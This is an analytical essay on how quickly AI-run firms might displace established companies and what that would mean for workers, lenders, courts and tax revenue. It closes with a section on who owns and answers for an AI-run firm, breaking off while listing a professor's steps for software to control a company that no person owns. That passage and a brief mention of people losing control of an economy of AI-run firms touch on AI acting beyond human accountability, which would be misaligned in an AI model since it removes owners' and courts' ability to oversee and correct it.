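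Skyfall, an AI startup, announced in July 2026 that it plans to buy a company and have its AI run it. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that Skyfall intends to pay up to $1 million for a small online retailer or a company selling software to businesses. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months and has promised to publish its failures as well as its successes.

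The acquired company would already have customers, which AI-run businesses struggled to find in the trials, and perhaps years of records that the AI could learn from. But to double revenue in six months, the AI would have to increase it by about 12% a month, which it could do only by finding many new customers or selling much more to existing ones.

Revenue is also a poor target, because an AI could reach it by spending more on advertising than the new sales were worth. It would be better to compare the company's profit after computing costs with that of similar companies still run by people. If the AI succeeded, Skyfall could buy more companies instead of building each one from nothing, though each purchase would require more money and a willing seller.

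## How fast replacement could go

A short calculation illustrates how much replacement could speed up the spread of AI through an industry. It is not a forecast, because nobody has yet measured how fast AI-based entrants are taking business from established firms.

### Adding replacement to conversion

Let L(t) be the share of an industry's output that firms still produce the old way after t years. Each year, established firms convert a fraction c of the remaining old output, and entrants replace a fraction x of it. Then:

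L(t) = e^(−(c + x)t)

Half of the old output has gone after 0.693/(c + x) years.

| Conversion a year (c) | Replacement a year (x) | Years until half the old output has gone | Old output left after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 23 | 86% | 74% |
| 3% | 2% | 14 | 78% | 61% |
| 3% | 20% | 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 3 | 33% | 11% |

A conversion rate of 3% is on the cautious side, since Mansfield's figures for industrial innovations suggest about 3.5 to 7%. The last row of the table shows that fast conversion would work just as well as fast replacement. The case for replacement is that x could more easily rise to 20% than c could.

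Many industries, however, are hard to enter. If entrants replace 30% of the economy's output at 20% a year and the rest at 2%, then 64% of output is still produced the old way after five years. After ten years the figure is 45%, nearly all of it in the industries that are hard to enter. The five-year figure would be 32% if all output were open to fast replacement and 78% if none were.

Letting entrants into more industries would lower the five-year figure more than speeding them up where they can already enter. Doubling the open share of the economy to 60% would lower the figure from 64% to 50%, while doubling the fast rate to 40% would lower it only to 58%.

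### Why entrants start slowly

A logistic curve describes the growth of AI-based entrants better than a constant replacement rate of 20%, because entrants with almost no customers cannot take a fifth of a market in a year. Suppose the entrants have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their output to everyone else's doubles every year, which is a diffusion speed of about 0.69. They reach half the market in 6.6 years and 90% in 9.8 years. At a speed of 0.15, they take 31 years to reach half and 45 years to reach 90%.

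On a logistic curve, the replacement rate at any moment is the diffusion speed multiplied by the entrants' share:

x = r × s

With yearly doubling, entrants that hold 1% of the market replace only 0.7% of the old output a year. After more than five years, they hold 29% of the market and replace 20% a year. At a speed of 0.15, they never reach that 20% rate.

If established firms also convert at 3% a year, and entrants take customers equally from converted and unconverted firms, yearly doubling leaves 65% of output produced the old way after five years and 7% after ten. In practice, entrants would probably grow more slowly as more of their rivals converted, because those rivals would have similar costs.

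### Ordinary rates of closure

American businesses close often, but most that close are small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) shows that about 1.2 million private workplaces, roughly 13% of the total, closed permanently in the year to June 2025. They had employed about 3.6 million people, or 2.7% of private-sector workers. In the worst quarter since 2016, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, permanent closures removed 1.0% of jobs. Replacement at 20% a year would be five times that quarter's rate and would have to continue for years.

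Ordinary closures could produce a replacement rate close to 2% if AI-based entrants picked up about three quarters of the closed companies' business. Most closures today have nothing to do with AI, and the customers often go to another firm that works the same way.

Large companies rarely disappear suddenly. In the year to March 2026, firms with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 96% of the jobs lost at closing firms. Firms with at least 250 employees lost about 18,000 jobs through closure, out of roughly 75 million. But they cut 7.1 million jobs by shrinking, so if entrants began to replace large companies, the effect would appear first in job cuts at firms that were still open.

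Gross job losses at closing and shrinking workplaces came to almost 23% of private employment over the same year. New and growing workplaces added slightly more jobs than that. Some of these losses and gains come from workplaces that shrink in one quarter and grow again in the next. Still, the American economy already moves jobs between employers on about the scale that 20% replacement would involve, although in that case almost all the movement would have to be from firms using older methods to firms built on AI.

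Using Census Bureau data, Newman and Fikri report that 9.0% of American firms closed in 2021 and that new firms employed just 1.7% of workers, the lowest share on record. Firms at least 16 years old employed more than three quarters of workers. If every new firm that year had been built on AI and had produced five times as much per worker as other firms, new firms would have supplied about 8% of output. Low hiring by startups would therefore do little to limit replacement if AI raised output per worker enough.

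Official figures could also miss the early stages of replacement. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* reported 501,609 applications to start a business in October 2026, but projected that only 27,867 would lead to a firm with a payroll within a year. An AI-run firm with no employees would not appear in the second number, however much it sold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics waits three quarters before it counts a closure as permanent. In that time, entrants whose output doubled every year relative to that of established companies could go from 10% of a market to 16%.

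### The fastest turnovers of the past

Some entrants have taken over a market within a few years. Google's Android software ran about 4% of the smartphones sold in 2009 and about two thirds in 2012, taking share mostly from Nokia, BlackBerry and Microsoft. That is a diffusion speed of about 1.3, nearly twice as fast as yearly doubling. Google gave the software away, and established manufacturers such as Samsung built the phones, so Google needed no factories. Customers already replaced their phones every few years, which gave them regular chances to switch.

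Netflix took longer to defeat the video rental chain Blockbuster. Netflix was founded in 1997 and at first sent DVDs by post. Blockbuster kept growing until 2004, when it had about 9,000 shops, and went bankrupt in 2010. Blockbuster collapsed in six years, but Netflix had needed seven years before that to become a serious threat.

The table compares Android with three cases from farming, milling and steel. The last column shows how long each technology would take to go from 1% to 50% if it kept the same speed throughout.

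| Case | Main route | Speed a year | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power in American mills, 1860–1880 | Replacement | 0.045 | About 100 |
| Minimills in steel bar, 1977–2002 | Replacement | 0.10 | About 45 |
| Hybrid corn, in the faster example | Conversion | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Android phones, 2009–2012 | Replacement of rival software; conversion by phone makers | 1.3 | 3.5 |

Steam power spread very slowly even though about 16% of mills closed each year, so a high closure rate does not necessarily mean that a new technology is spreading quickly.

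Yearly doubling is thus within the range of past experience, but the two faster cases had unusual advantages. Farmers could plant the new seed with the land and tools they had, and Android spread on phones made in other companies' factories. Both cases are also famous partly because they succeeded so quickly, so they are weak evidence about the typical entrant.

### What fast growth would require

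In an industry with 500,000 workers and sales of $100 billion a year, AI-based entrants would have to add $49 billion in yearly sales to go from 1% of the market to half of it in 6.6 years.

To replace established companies, AI systems would first need customers to switch. In the fastest year, about 17% of the whole market would move to them. By comparison, only about 2% of British adults a year use the official service for switching bank accounts, so customers would need a much stronger reason to move.

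Hiring would be a lesser problem. If AI-native firms needed a fifth of the usual staff for the same output, they would grow from 1,000 workers to 50,000 by the time they held half the market, or by about 80% a year. Established firms would lay off about 245,000, so there would be no shortage of experienced applicants. The difficulty would be choosing, training and managing so many new people. If entrants could increase their staff by only 50% a year, they would take almost ten years to reach half the market, a delay that AI-run firms would avoid.

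Entrants' need for outside money would depend on their trade. A firm that puts all its profit into growth can expand each year by its profit margin divided by the capital it needs for each extra dollar of yearly sales. With a 10% margin, a firm that needs 20 cents of capital per dollar, as an office business might, can grow by 50% a year without investors, while a manufacturer that needs $1 can grow by 10%. Even the office business would need a 20% margin to double every year, and entrants that cut prices to win customers might not earn that much, in which case investors would have to supply the rest of the capital.

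The computing power an AI-run firm needs would grow 50-fold if the amount used per unit of output stayed the same. If more efficient models and chips halved that amount every year, the firm could double its output each year without more computing power. A single industry could probably get enough computing power in either case, but it would be harder for many industries to expand at once. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026. He also said that building AI infrastructure had accounted for most of America's economic growth in late 2025. This construction is already large enough to compete with other industries for power, workers and finance.

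### When AI might be capable enough

The calculations so far do not include the time until AI can do the work of a firm, and forecasts of that time differ by decades.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected it in 2047.

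The panel's definition of AGI is only a loose guide to when AI could replace established companies. AI that cost five times as much as people could not undercut an established accountancy practice, so AGI might exist for some time before it threatened many firms. But an AI-run practice only needs AI that can do accountancy and run a small business, which could arrive long before AI that excels in every occupation.

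The panel may also have been too cautious about near-term progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could manage tasks of just over three hours.

In late 2025, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that AI might need another five to ten years to learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His main reason is how quickly AI learned to solve hard mathematical problems. He thinks AI research is similar because researchers can measure whether a new training method works. He also thinks automated research would then produce AI that is good at everything else.

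Applying that argument to businesses requires a further step, because business results take longer to appear and are harder to check than a proof. A founder may wait months to learn whether a price or a product was right. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel called it "totally wrong" to look at an existing system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work.

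Ege Erdil, who helped Patel develop the essay on fully automated firms and now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a November 2026 debate reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself over the next three years with a fixed supply of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is harder to reach than matching experts because it includes physical work.

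Fast replacement could begin when capable AI arrives, and the logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how long it would then take. The table assumes that entrants hold 1% of a market at that point.

| Forecast of capability | Capable AI | Entrants reach half the market at a speed of 0.69 | At a speed of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 2030 | 2037 | 2061 |
| Superforecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 2054 | 2078 |
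| Experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2057 | 2081 |

The assumed diffusion speed changes the result by 24 years, slightly more than the 20 years between Patel's forecast and the median expert's. Someone who agreed with Patel about AI but expected entrants to grow at only 0.15 a year would give a later date than someone who accepted the experts' 2050 and expected entrants to double every year.

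### What forecasters expect of the economy

Experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than about when such AI will arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated these two sources of disagreement by asking for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. It told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms used it.

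*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a study summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a rapid-progress scenario in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and as cheaply and reliably as a person. Economists gave this a 14% chance by 2030. Even then, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or ten million jobs. The economists were very unsure, with a range of 1% to 7% for growth in the rapid scenario.

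Several of their reasons concern the time it takes to convert existing companies to a new technology. They mentioned that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and computers spread, and that businesses take time to integrate new tools. AI that could run a company would let new companies avoid some of that delay, so these reasons are weaker in the rapid scenario than in the others. Their other reasons, such as the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, apply to new companies too.

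Modest forecasts of economic growth do not rule out fast replacement. If entrants took half of the accountancy market and did the same work with a fifth of the staff, total output would rise only as the people who lost their jobs found other work. So growth could stay near 2.5% while many established firms closed.

A much-quoted gap between two other forecasts is poor evidence about diffusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to the paper, the second milestone also requires economic deployment. But the researchers, surveyed in 2023, were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The 69-year gap probably has more to do with the second question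 being about whole occupations instead of separate tasks.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) divides people who expect AI to displace workers into the "alarmed", who think it will substitute for much white-collar labour within roughly a decade, and the "patient", who expect change over several decades. Some of the alarmed worry that competition from AI-first businesses will speed up layoffs. By the calculation above, half of the old output would disappear in ten years if conversion and replacement added up to about 7% a year. It would take 40 years if they added up to about 1.7%, which is less than the 3% assumed for conversion alone.

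With conversion at 3%, the alarmed view therefore requires replacement of only 4% a year, far less than 20%. That would be equivalent to companies closing permanently at the spring 2020 pace for a decade, with AI-based entrants taking over all the lost business.

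## What fast replacement would do to workers, lenders and public finances

An established firm that converts to AI can spread job cuts over several years by not replacing retirees and by retraining some other workers. If an AI-based entrant instead drives the firm out of business, everyone there loses their job at about the same time, including people whose work AI cannot do. The firm's suppliers lose a customer, and its debts fall due.

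Suppose an accountancy practice has 100 employees and AI could do the work of 60. If the practice adopts AI, the other 40 keep their jobs. If it closes, the AI-native firm that takes its clients may also need 40 people, but it can hire them anywhere. The old staff lose the value of what economists call firm-specific skill, such as knowing how the practice's filing system works and which clients send their receipts late. A supplier that had built software around the practice's procedures loses that investment too.

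When a firm lays off only some of its staff, other employers may suspect that it chose the weakest. Workers who lose their jobs because the whole firm closes avoid that suspicion. The economists Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz found in 1991 that American white-collar workers took smaller pay cuts after a plant closure than after a selective layoff. This advantage probably shrinks when many similar firms close at once, because their former employees compete for the same jobs.

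### Workers' earnings after a mass layoff

People who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff usually earn less for many years. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with one employer. About six years after leaving, workers from sharply shrinking firms were still losing about 25% of their former earnings each year. Even people who found work in the same industry lost a lot, which suggests that part of their old pay had depended on staying with that employer.

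Pennsylvania's heavy industry was in deep trouble at the time, so the 25% figure may be too high for a healthier economy. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used US Social Security records to test how much the state of the economy matters. They estimated how much men lost in earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff, if they had been in their job for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, those losses would be $84,000 and $168,000.

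Fast enough replacement could itself push unemployment into the more costly range. Suppose entrants replace 20% of output a year in industries that make up 30% of the American economy. About 6% of private-sector workers, or 8 million people, would then lose their jobs each year, on top of the usual turnover. If each took six months to find work, about 4 million more people would be unemployed at any time, enough to raise an unemployment rate of 4.5% to about 7%. If each took nine months, the rate would reach 8%. More competition for jobs would lengthen the search, which would raise unemployment further.

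Fast replacement could harm some places much more than the country as a whole. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that Chinese imports caused about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Areas whose factories competed with Chinese goods had lower employment and wages for at least a decade. When the three economists extended their data to 2019, about nine years after the growth in Chinese imports had levelled off, they found that employment and income per person in those areas were still depressed. Few people had moved away, and government benefits had replaced only a small part of the lost income.

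For a town, losing its employers to an AI-run firm elsewhere would be much like losing them to imports. Accountants and lawyers are more evenly spread across the country than furniture and textile factories were, and many live in large cities with other employers. Call centres and insurance back offices are more concentrated, so the towns that depend on them are at greater risk.

There was little sign of mass displacement by late 2026. Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that studies comparing occupations by their exposure to AI often find no clear relative fall in employment. Young workers may be an exception. Tawil cites Stanford research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. A fall in junior hiring is more consistent with gradual change inside firms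 than with firms closing.

### How losses would reach lenders

Many established firms have borrowed against profits they expected to last. Suppose a software company earns $20 million a year and owes $100 million at 10% interest. AI-based entrants then force it to cut its prices, and its earnings fall to $8 million, which doesn't cover the $10 million of annual interest. If a buyer would pay five times its annual earnings, the company is worth $40 million and the lenders lose $60 million. Once its customers leave, a software company has little of value left to sell, unlike a bankrupt steel mill, which still has land and machinery.

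In March 2026 Anton Korinek told Bloomberg that the transition to AI might involve "stranded assets, debt overhang and the potential for sharp market corrections". A stranded asset is one that loses its value before its owner has recovered the cost. A firm has debt overhang when it owes so much that its owners would gain nothing from a worthwhile investment.

Debt overhang could prevent an established firm from rebuilding itself around AI. Suppose a company owes $100 million but is now worth only $60 million, and a $10 million rebuild would raise its value to $85 million. The gain would exceed the cost by $15 million, but the lenders have first claim on the whole $85 million, so the owners would spend $10 million and get nothing back. The lenders could solve the problem by cancelling part of the debt, but that gets harder to negotiate as the number of lenders grows.

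In the same article, Simon Johnson was most worried about losses inside the banking system and said, "What you don't want is to infect the credit." Losses can spread because a lender that loses money on some borrowers has less to lend to others, including healthy ones.

Software is the best early test of these warnings. Much of the lending to software companies comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses. Their loans to firms that sell software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion at the end of 2025, about 19% of all direct loans, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks.

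*AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) examined business development companies, American funds that are one visible part of this market. These funds had lent about $115 billion to software firms. AI threatens those firms' income because it can do the job of some software more cheaply and makes competing products cheaper to develop. Even firms that keep their customers may therefore have to accept lower profit margins. About three quarters of this lending to software firms went to those selling products that AI can most directly replace, such as office and automation tools.

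Several lenders could lose money at the same time. About 60% of the funds' software lending went to companies that had borrowed from at least seven funds, up from under 10% in 2015. The five largest funds held about 37% of the software loans. About a quarter of the loans were in funds that let investors withdraw money, typically up to 5% of the fund every three months. If investors rushed to withdraw, these funds might have to sell loans when few buyers wanted them.

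Few software borrowers were defaulting, however. The rating agency Fitch tracks about 1,300 American private-credit borrowers, and 6.3% of them defaulted in the year to August 2026, the highest rate in that series. The rate was 9.9% in health care and in manufacturing but 0.6% in software, the lowest of any sector, according to 杨's *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%，再创新高，软件行业违约率却降至0.6%*. The software figure is probably somewhat too low, because Fitch classifies some software firms under the industries they serve, according to Reuters' *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026).

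Using a different measure, the investment bank Houlihan Lokey found that defaults nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 1.5% of the money lent. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that about 98% of the increase came from borrowers breaking a condition of their loan, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings, rather than missing a payment. Health care had the highest rate, mainly because companies had borrowed heavily to buy other companies. High debts and interest rates therefore explain the rise much better than AI does.

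Low defaults are only weak evidence that software lending is safe, because customers with annual contracts take time to leave and some borrowers can add interest to their debt instead of paying it in cash. According to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026), Morgan Stanley analysts predicted in March 2026 that AI would push the default rate in direct lending to 8%, although they saw no material effect yet. The rating agency KBRA was more optimistic. It expected most software borrowers to have enough time and money to adapt, and lenders to absorb the losses from the rest.

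A rough calculation supports KBRA's view as long as the losses stay within software. If a fifth of the business development companies' software loans defaulted and the funds recovered half the money, they would lose $11.5 billion, or about 2% of their $550 billion in assets. They also borrow much less than banks do relative to their capital, so they could bear larger losses. Replacement would be more dangerous to lenders if it spread through several heavily indebted industries at once.

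Lenders can cut back long before they suffer large losses. *Private Credit* (Vukelj, 2026) reports that direct lending to software firms owned by private-equity investors was already declining by October 2026. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* listed AI's effect on established companies' business models among investors' concerns about risky loans. It also reported that some banks were examining their links to private credit more closely after several unrelated failures, which could make borrowing harder for other companies.

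Tighter lending would make it harder for established firms to borrow for conversion to AI or to refinance old debts, so more of them would close. It would also slow the growth of new firms that depend on outside money. An economy could therefore lose old firms faster than new ones could take over their work.

### Borrowing by AI developers

The Bank of England's warning in November 2026 was mainly about a different group of borrowers. The next edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Much of the borrowing pays for data centres. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

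Companies that build data centres may be unable to repay their debts if AI earns less than they expected, as may established firms with older methods if AI works so well that their customers leave. Judge (2026) therefore calls AI spending a "coin-flip of nightmares", with financial instability if the spending fails and an employment shock if it succeeds.

A lender with loans to both software firms and AI developers has some protection, because one group's success may offset the other's failure. But both could fail if AI were good enough to force software firms to cut their prices, while competition kept AI developers' revenue too low to repay their debts. Private-credit funds are increasingly exposed to both groups. The July report cites an OECD estimate that AI investment's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

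*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) argues that governments should pay more attention to the labour market than to the financial system. Governments have well-practised ways to rescue banks, but the slow recovery from Chinese import competition suggests that they are much worse at helping displaced workers.

### Whether bankruptcy courts could cope

Most firms that close never go through bankruptcy court. American businesses filed about 24,000 bankruptcy cases in the year to September 2025, roughly one for every 50 workplaces that closed permanently. An owner with few debts can pay them and stop trading. Courts matter when a firm owes more than it can pay and its creditors have to share what is left.

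US bankruptcy courts have handled more cases in the past than they do now. Total filings, mostly by households, reached about 1.6 million in 2010, compared with about 557,000 in the year to September 2025. Businesses filed about 61,000 cases in 2009, and business filings could double from their current level without exceeding that number. But one large company's case can take far more of a judge's time than hundreds of household cases, and the United States has only about 300 bankruptcy judges. Workers who lost their jobs would also file more cases.

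Bankruptcy courts liquidate fewer companies and let more reorganise when they are busier. The economist Benjamin Iverson found this by studying what happened after a 2005 law sharply reduced household bankruptcies, which relieved some courts more than others. In busier courts, reorganised companies spent longer in bankruptcy, and companies whose cases were dismissed were more likely to file again within three years. Local banks also wrote off more business loans. In a wave of replacement, crowded courts might therefore keep failing firms open for longer, which would slow the transfer of their staff and premises to other firms.

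In 2020 Iverson and two colleagues estimated that the United States might need between 50 and 246 temporary bankruptcy judges because of the pandemic. The expected surge in cases did not come, because government aid and patient lenders kept many firms going. Those firms' customers had mostly stayed at home, and many came back. Customers who had moved to a cheaper AI-based supplier would be less likely to return, so similar aid would often only postpone a firm's closure.

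### Taxes, pensions and health insurance

The US government gets about half of its revenue from personal income tax and a third from payroll taxes, but only about a tenth from tax on company profits. A single American earning $100,000 pays about $13,000 in federal income tax, and the worker and employer together pay $15,300 in payroll taxes, so the government receives about $28,000 from that job.

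Suppose an AI-run firm spends $20,000 on computing to do the same work, for which an employer would have paid $107,650, including its share of payroll tax. The AI-run firm saves almost $88,000. If it kept all of this as profit, the 21% federal profits tax would raise about $18,000. If competition forced it to pass the saving on to customers, there would be no extra profit to tax. Customers would spend the money on other things, which would bring in some tax, and the supplier of computing would pay some too. But tax revenue would probably fall until the displaced worker found another job.

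Public spending would rise at the same time. American employers fund unemployment benefits through a tax that usually increases after they lay people off. A company that has closed stops paying this tax, so surviving employers have to cover its former workers' benefits. Korinek (2025), in *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, warns that displaced workers, sudden shifts in company revenue and lower tax receipts could together lead to defaults by households, firms and governments, especially if interest rates also rose. According to the Bank of England, government bond yields in several advanced economies had reached their highest levels in nearly two decades by November 2026, so borrowing to cover lost revenue would be expensive.

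Retirement savings are relatively safe. Most American employees with a workplace pension have an individual account that the employer's creditors cannot touch, so if the company closes, contributions stop but workers keep what they have saved. Only about 15% of private-sector workers have access to a traditional pension that promises a fixed income. If an employer fails without having set aside enough to pay these pensions, a federal insurer pays them up to a limit of around $90,000 a year for someone retiring at 65, so highly paid staff can lose part of theirs. The insurer charges the remaining employers to cover its costs.

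Health insurance is a more immediate problem in the United States, where about 150 million people get it through an employer. A worker who loses a job at a surviving company can usually stay on its health plan for up to 18 months by paying the full price. In 2025 the average family plan cost about $27,000, of which employees normally paid about a quarter. If the whole company closes and ends its plan, the worker loses this option and must buy a policy, join a relative's plan or qualify for a public programme.

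These arrangements also favour AI over workers. Tawil notes that a firm pays no health care costs or payroll taxes for an AI system, which gives it an advantage over a rival with employees. The rival may respond by cutting benefits. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told Bloomberg that companies tend to cut health care and other benefits before they cut pay. Conversion and the threat of replacement could therefore weaken workers' insurance even in firms that survive.

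### Which responses could start in time

Governments have introduced some kinds of help within weeks, but others have taken years:

| Response | Earlier example | Time from announcement or law to start |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment benefits | United States, March 2020 | A few weeks |
| Simpler bankruptcy for small firms | United States, 2019–2020 | Six months |
| Wage insurance | United States, 2002–2003 | One year |
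| New tax on consumption | Australia, 1998–2000 | Almost two years |

Unemployment insurance is the quickest response because the offices, records and rules already exist, but it covers only a small part of the loss. A typical American scheme replaces about half of a worker's wages for up to 26 weeks, which comes to at most a quarter of a year's pay. That is less than a fifth of the 1.4 years' earnings that Davis and von Wachter found workers lost in good times, and less than a tenth of the loss in bad times.

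Wage insurance is better suited to long-term losses because it pays people who have found a worse-paid job. If a worker's salary falls from $50,000 to $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays $5,000 a year. The United States ran such a scheme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below that age. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself.

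That American scheme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, so Congress would have to revive or replace it. Tawil recommends designing and testing wage insurance before anyone knows how much displacement AI will cause. A pilot would also show how to decide who qualifies. Officials could check whether a factory had lost business to imports, but they might struggle to prove that an office had closed because of AI. A scheme open to all displaced workers would avoid that problem but cost more.

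Faster bankruptcy procedures could help where a firm still has a viable business. The simplified American procedure is open only to firms with debts below a set limit, which Congress more than doubled within weeks in March 2020. Courts can also approve a plan quickly if the company and its main lenders agree on it in advance. Such a plan could cancel enough debt for the firm in the earlier example to pay for its $10 million conversion. It would do little for a firm that had already lost most of its customers, except release its staff and equipment sooner.

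Changing the tax base takes longer and involves harder choices. A government could raise its tax on company profits, but AI-based firms might report their profits in another country, or compete so hard that they earned little. A tax on computing would be easier to collect from a few large suppliers, but it would discourage conversion as well as replacement. A tax on consumption would still bring in money when AI did the work, because people would keep buying the results. But it would take a larger share of poor households' income unless the government compensated them. Preparing the law in advance would save time without committing anyone to use it.

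Governments could also slow the entry of AI-run firms. In trades that require a licence, regulators could start at once by refusing licences to these firms or issuing only a few each year. Limits in other trades would need a new law. A limit might give workers time to retrain or retire, and spread the demands on courts and benefit offices over more years. But it would also keep prices high, and established firms would press to make it permanent.

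Protecting established firms does not reliably protect jobs either. In 1973 France began to require approval from local boards for large new shops, partly to shield small shopkeepers. Marianne Bertrand and Francis Kramarz found that retail employment grew more slowly in areas whose boards rejected more applications. Established firms could also use the time protection gives them to automate, and many of their workers would then lose their jobs anyway.

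### The case for letting old firms close

Fast replacement would bring customers lower prices sooner. In the earlier example, an industry has sales of $100 billion a year, AI-based entrants win half the market, and established firms cut 245,000 jobs. If competition lowered prices across the industry by 20%, customers would save $20 billion a year. If the displaced workers had each earned $60,000 a year and lost 1.4 years' pay, their combined loss would be about $21 billion. If unemployment was high and they lost 2.8 years' pay, it would be about $41 billion. Customers' savings would exceed the workers' losses after about one to two years.

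The customers would therefore gain enough to compensate the workers, but nothing would require them to do so. A customer might save $50 a year while a worker lost more than $80,000. The calculation leaves out losses to owners and lenders and may understate what workers lose. A steelworker who lost a job in the 1980s could sometimes use the same skills at another mill, whereas an accountant whose firm lost its clients to AI might find that no employer still wanted an accountant's skills.

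New firms may also create work that nobody expected. Tawil notes that about 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that had not existed in 1940. But those occupations took up to 78 years to appear, and many displaced workers would need a new job within months. If AI could also do the new work, far fewer such jobs might appear this time.

In early 2026, Tom Barkin, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, was asked whether the central bank should counter AI's disruption of businesses and workers. He replied that creative destruction had been happening in the United States for hundreds of years and was "part of the essence of capitalism". His answer is more convincing for businesses than for their employees, who cannot spread risk across many jobs the way an investor can across many companies.

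Keeping failing firms alive can hurt healthy ones, as it did in Japan in the 1990s. Banks kept lending to companies that could not repay, partly to avoid admitting their own losses. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap found that healthy firms invested less and created fewer jobs in industries where many of these "zombie" companies survived. The weak firms held on to workers and customers and kept prices too low for better ones to grow.

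Lenders could repeat this mistake with AI. In August 2026 the largest group of defaults in Fitch's private-credit data came from struggling borrowers whose lenders had given them more time to repay. Extra time helps a company that is converting and will soon earn more. But if a company is steadily losing customers to AI-based rivals, extra time mostly lets its debts grow and means its staff look for other work later, perhaps at a worse time.

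## Who owns, answers for and controls a firm run by AI

When an ordinary company cheats its customers, a court can usually find the people who decided to do it. In an AI-run firm, the owner may know nothing about the decision, and the AI that made it cannot pay damages or go to prison. Some researchers worry more broadly that people could own an economy full of such firms and still lose control of it.

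### The people a company must have

A company is a legal person, so an AI system can work through one to own property, sign contracts and go to court. The company needs owners, who may be people or other companies. It usually also needs directors or managers, someone authorized to sign documents, and an address for receiving legal papers.

Corporations generally need human directors. Delaware, which requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, is the legal home of more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Britain requires at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity. Indian company law depends on establishing a natural person's state of mind and holding that person to account, as Jain explains in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*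 In 2014 a Hong Kong venture fund announced that a program called VITAL had a seat on its board, but it was never legally a director.

These rules do not stop an AI from making the decisions. A human director can sign whatever the AI proposes but remains responsible for signing it.

The American limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. Its owners, called members, can write almost any management arrangement into their operating agreement, and the manager can be another company. However, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI probably could not found an LLC alone because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, Government Technology reports.

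### Bayern's company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that software could control an LLC that no person owns. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, starts from the observation that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank account. The software could then acquire a company in three steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
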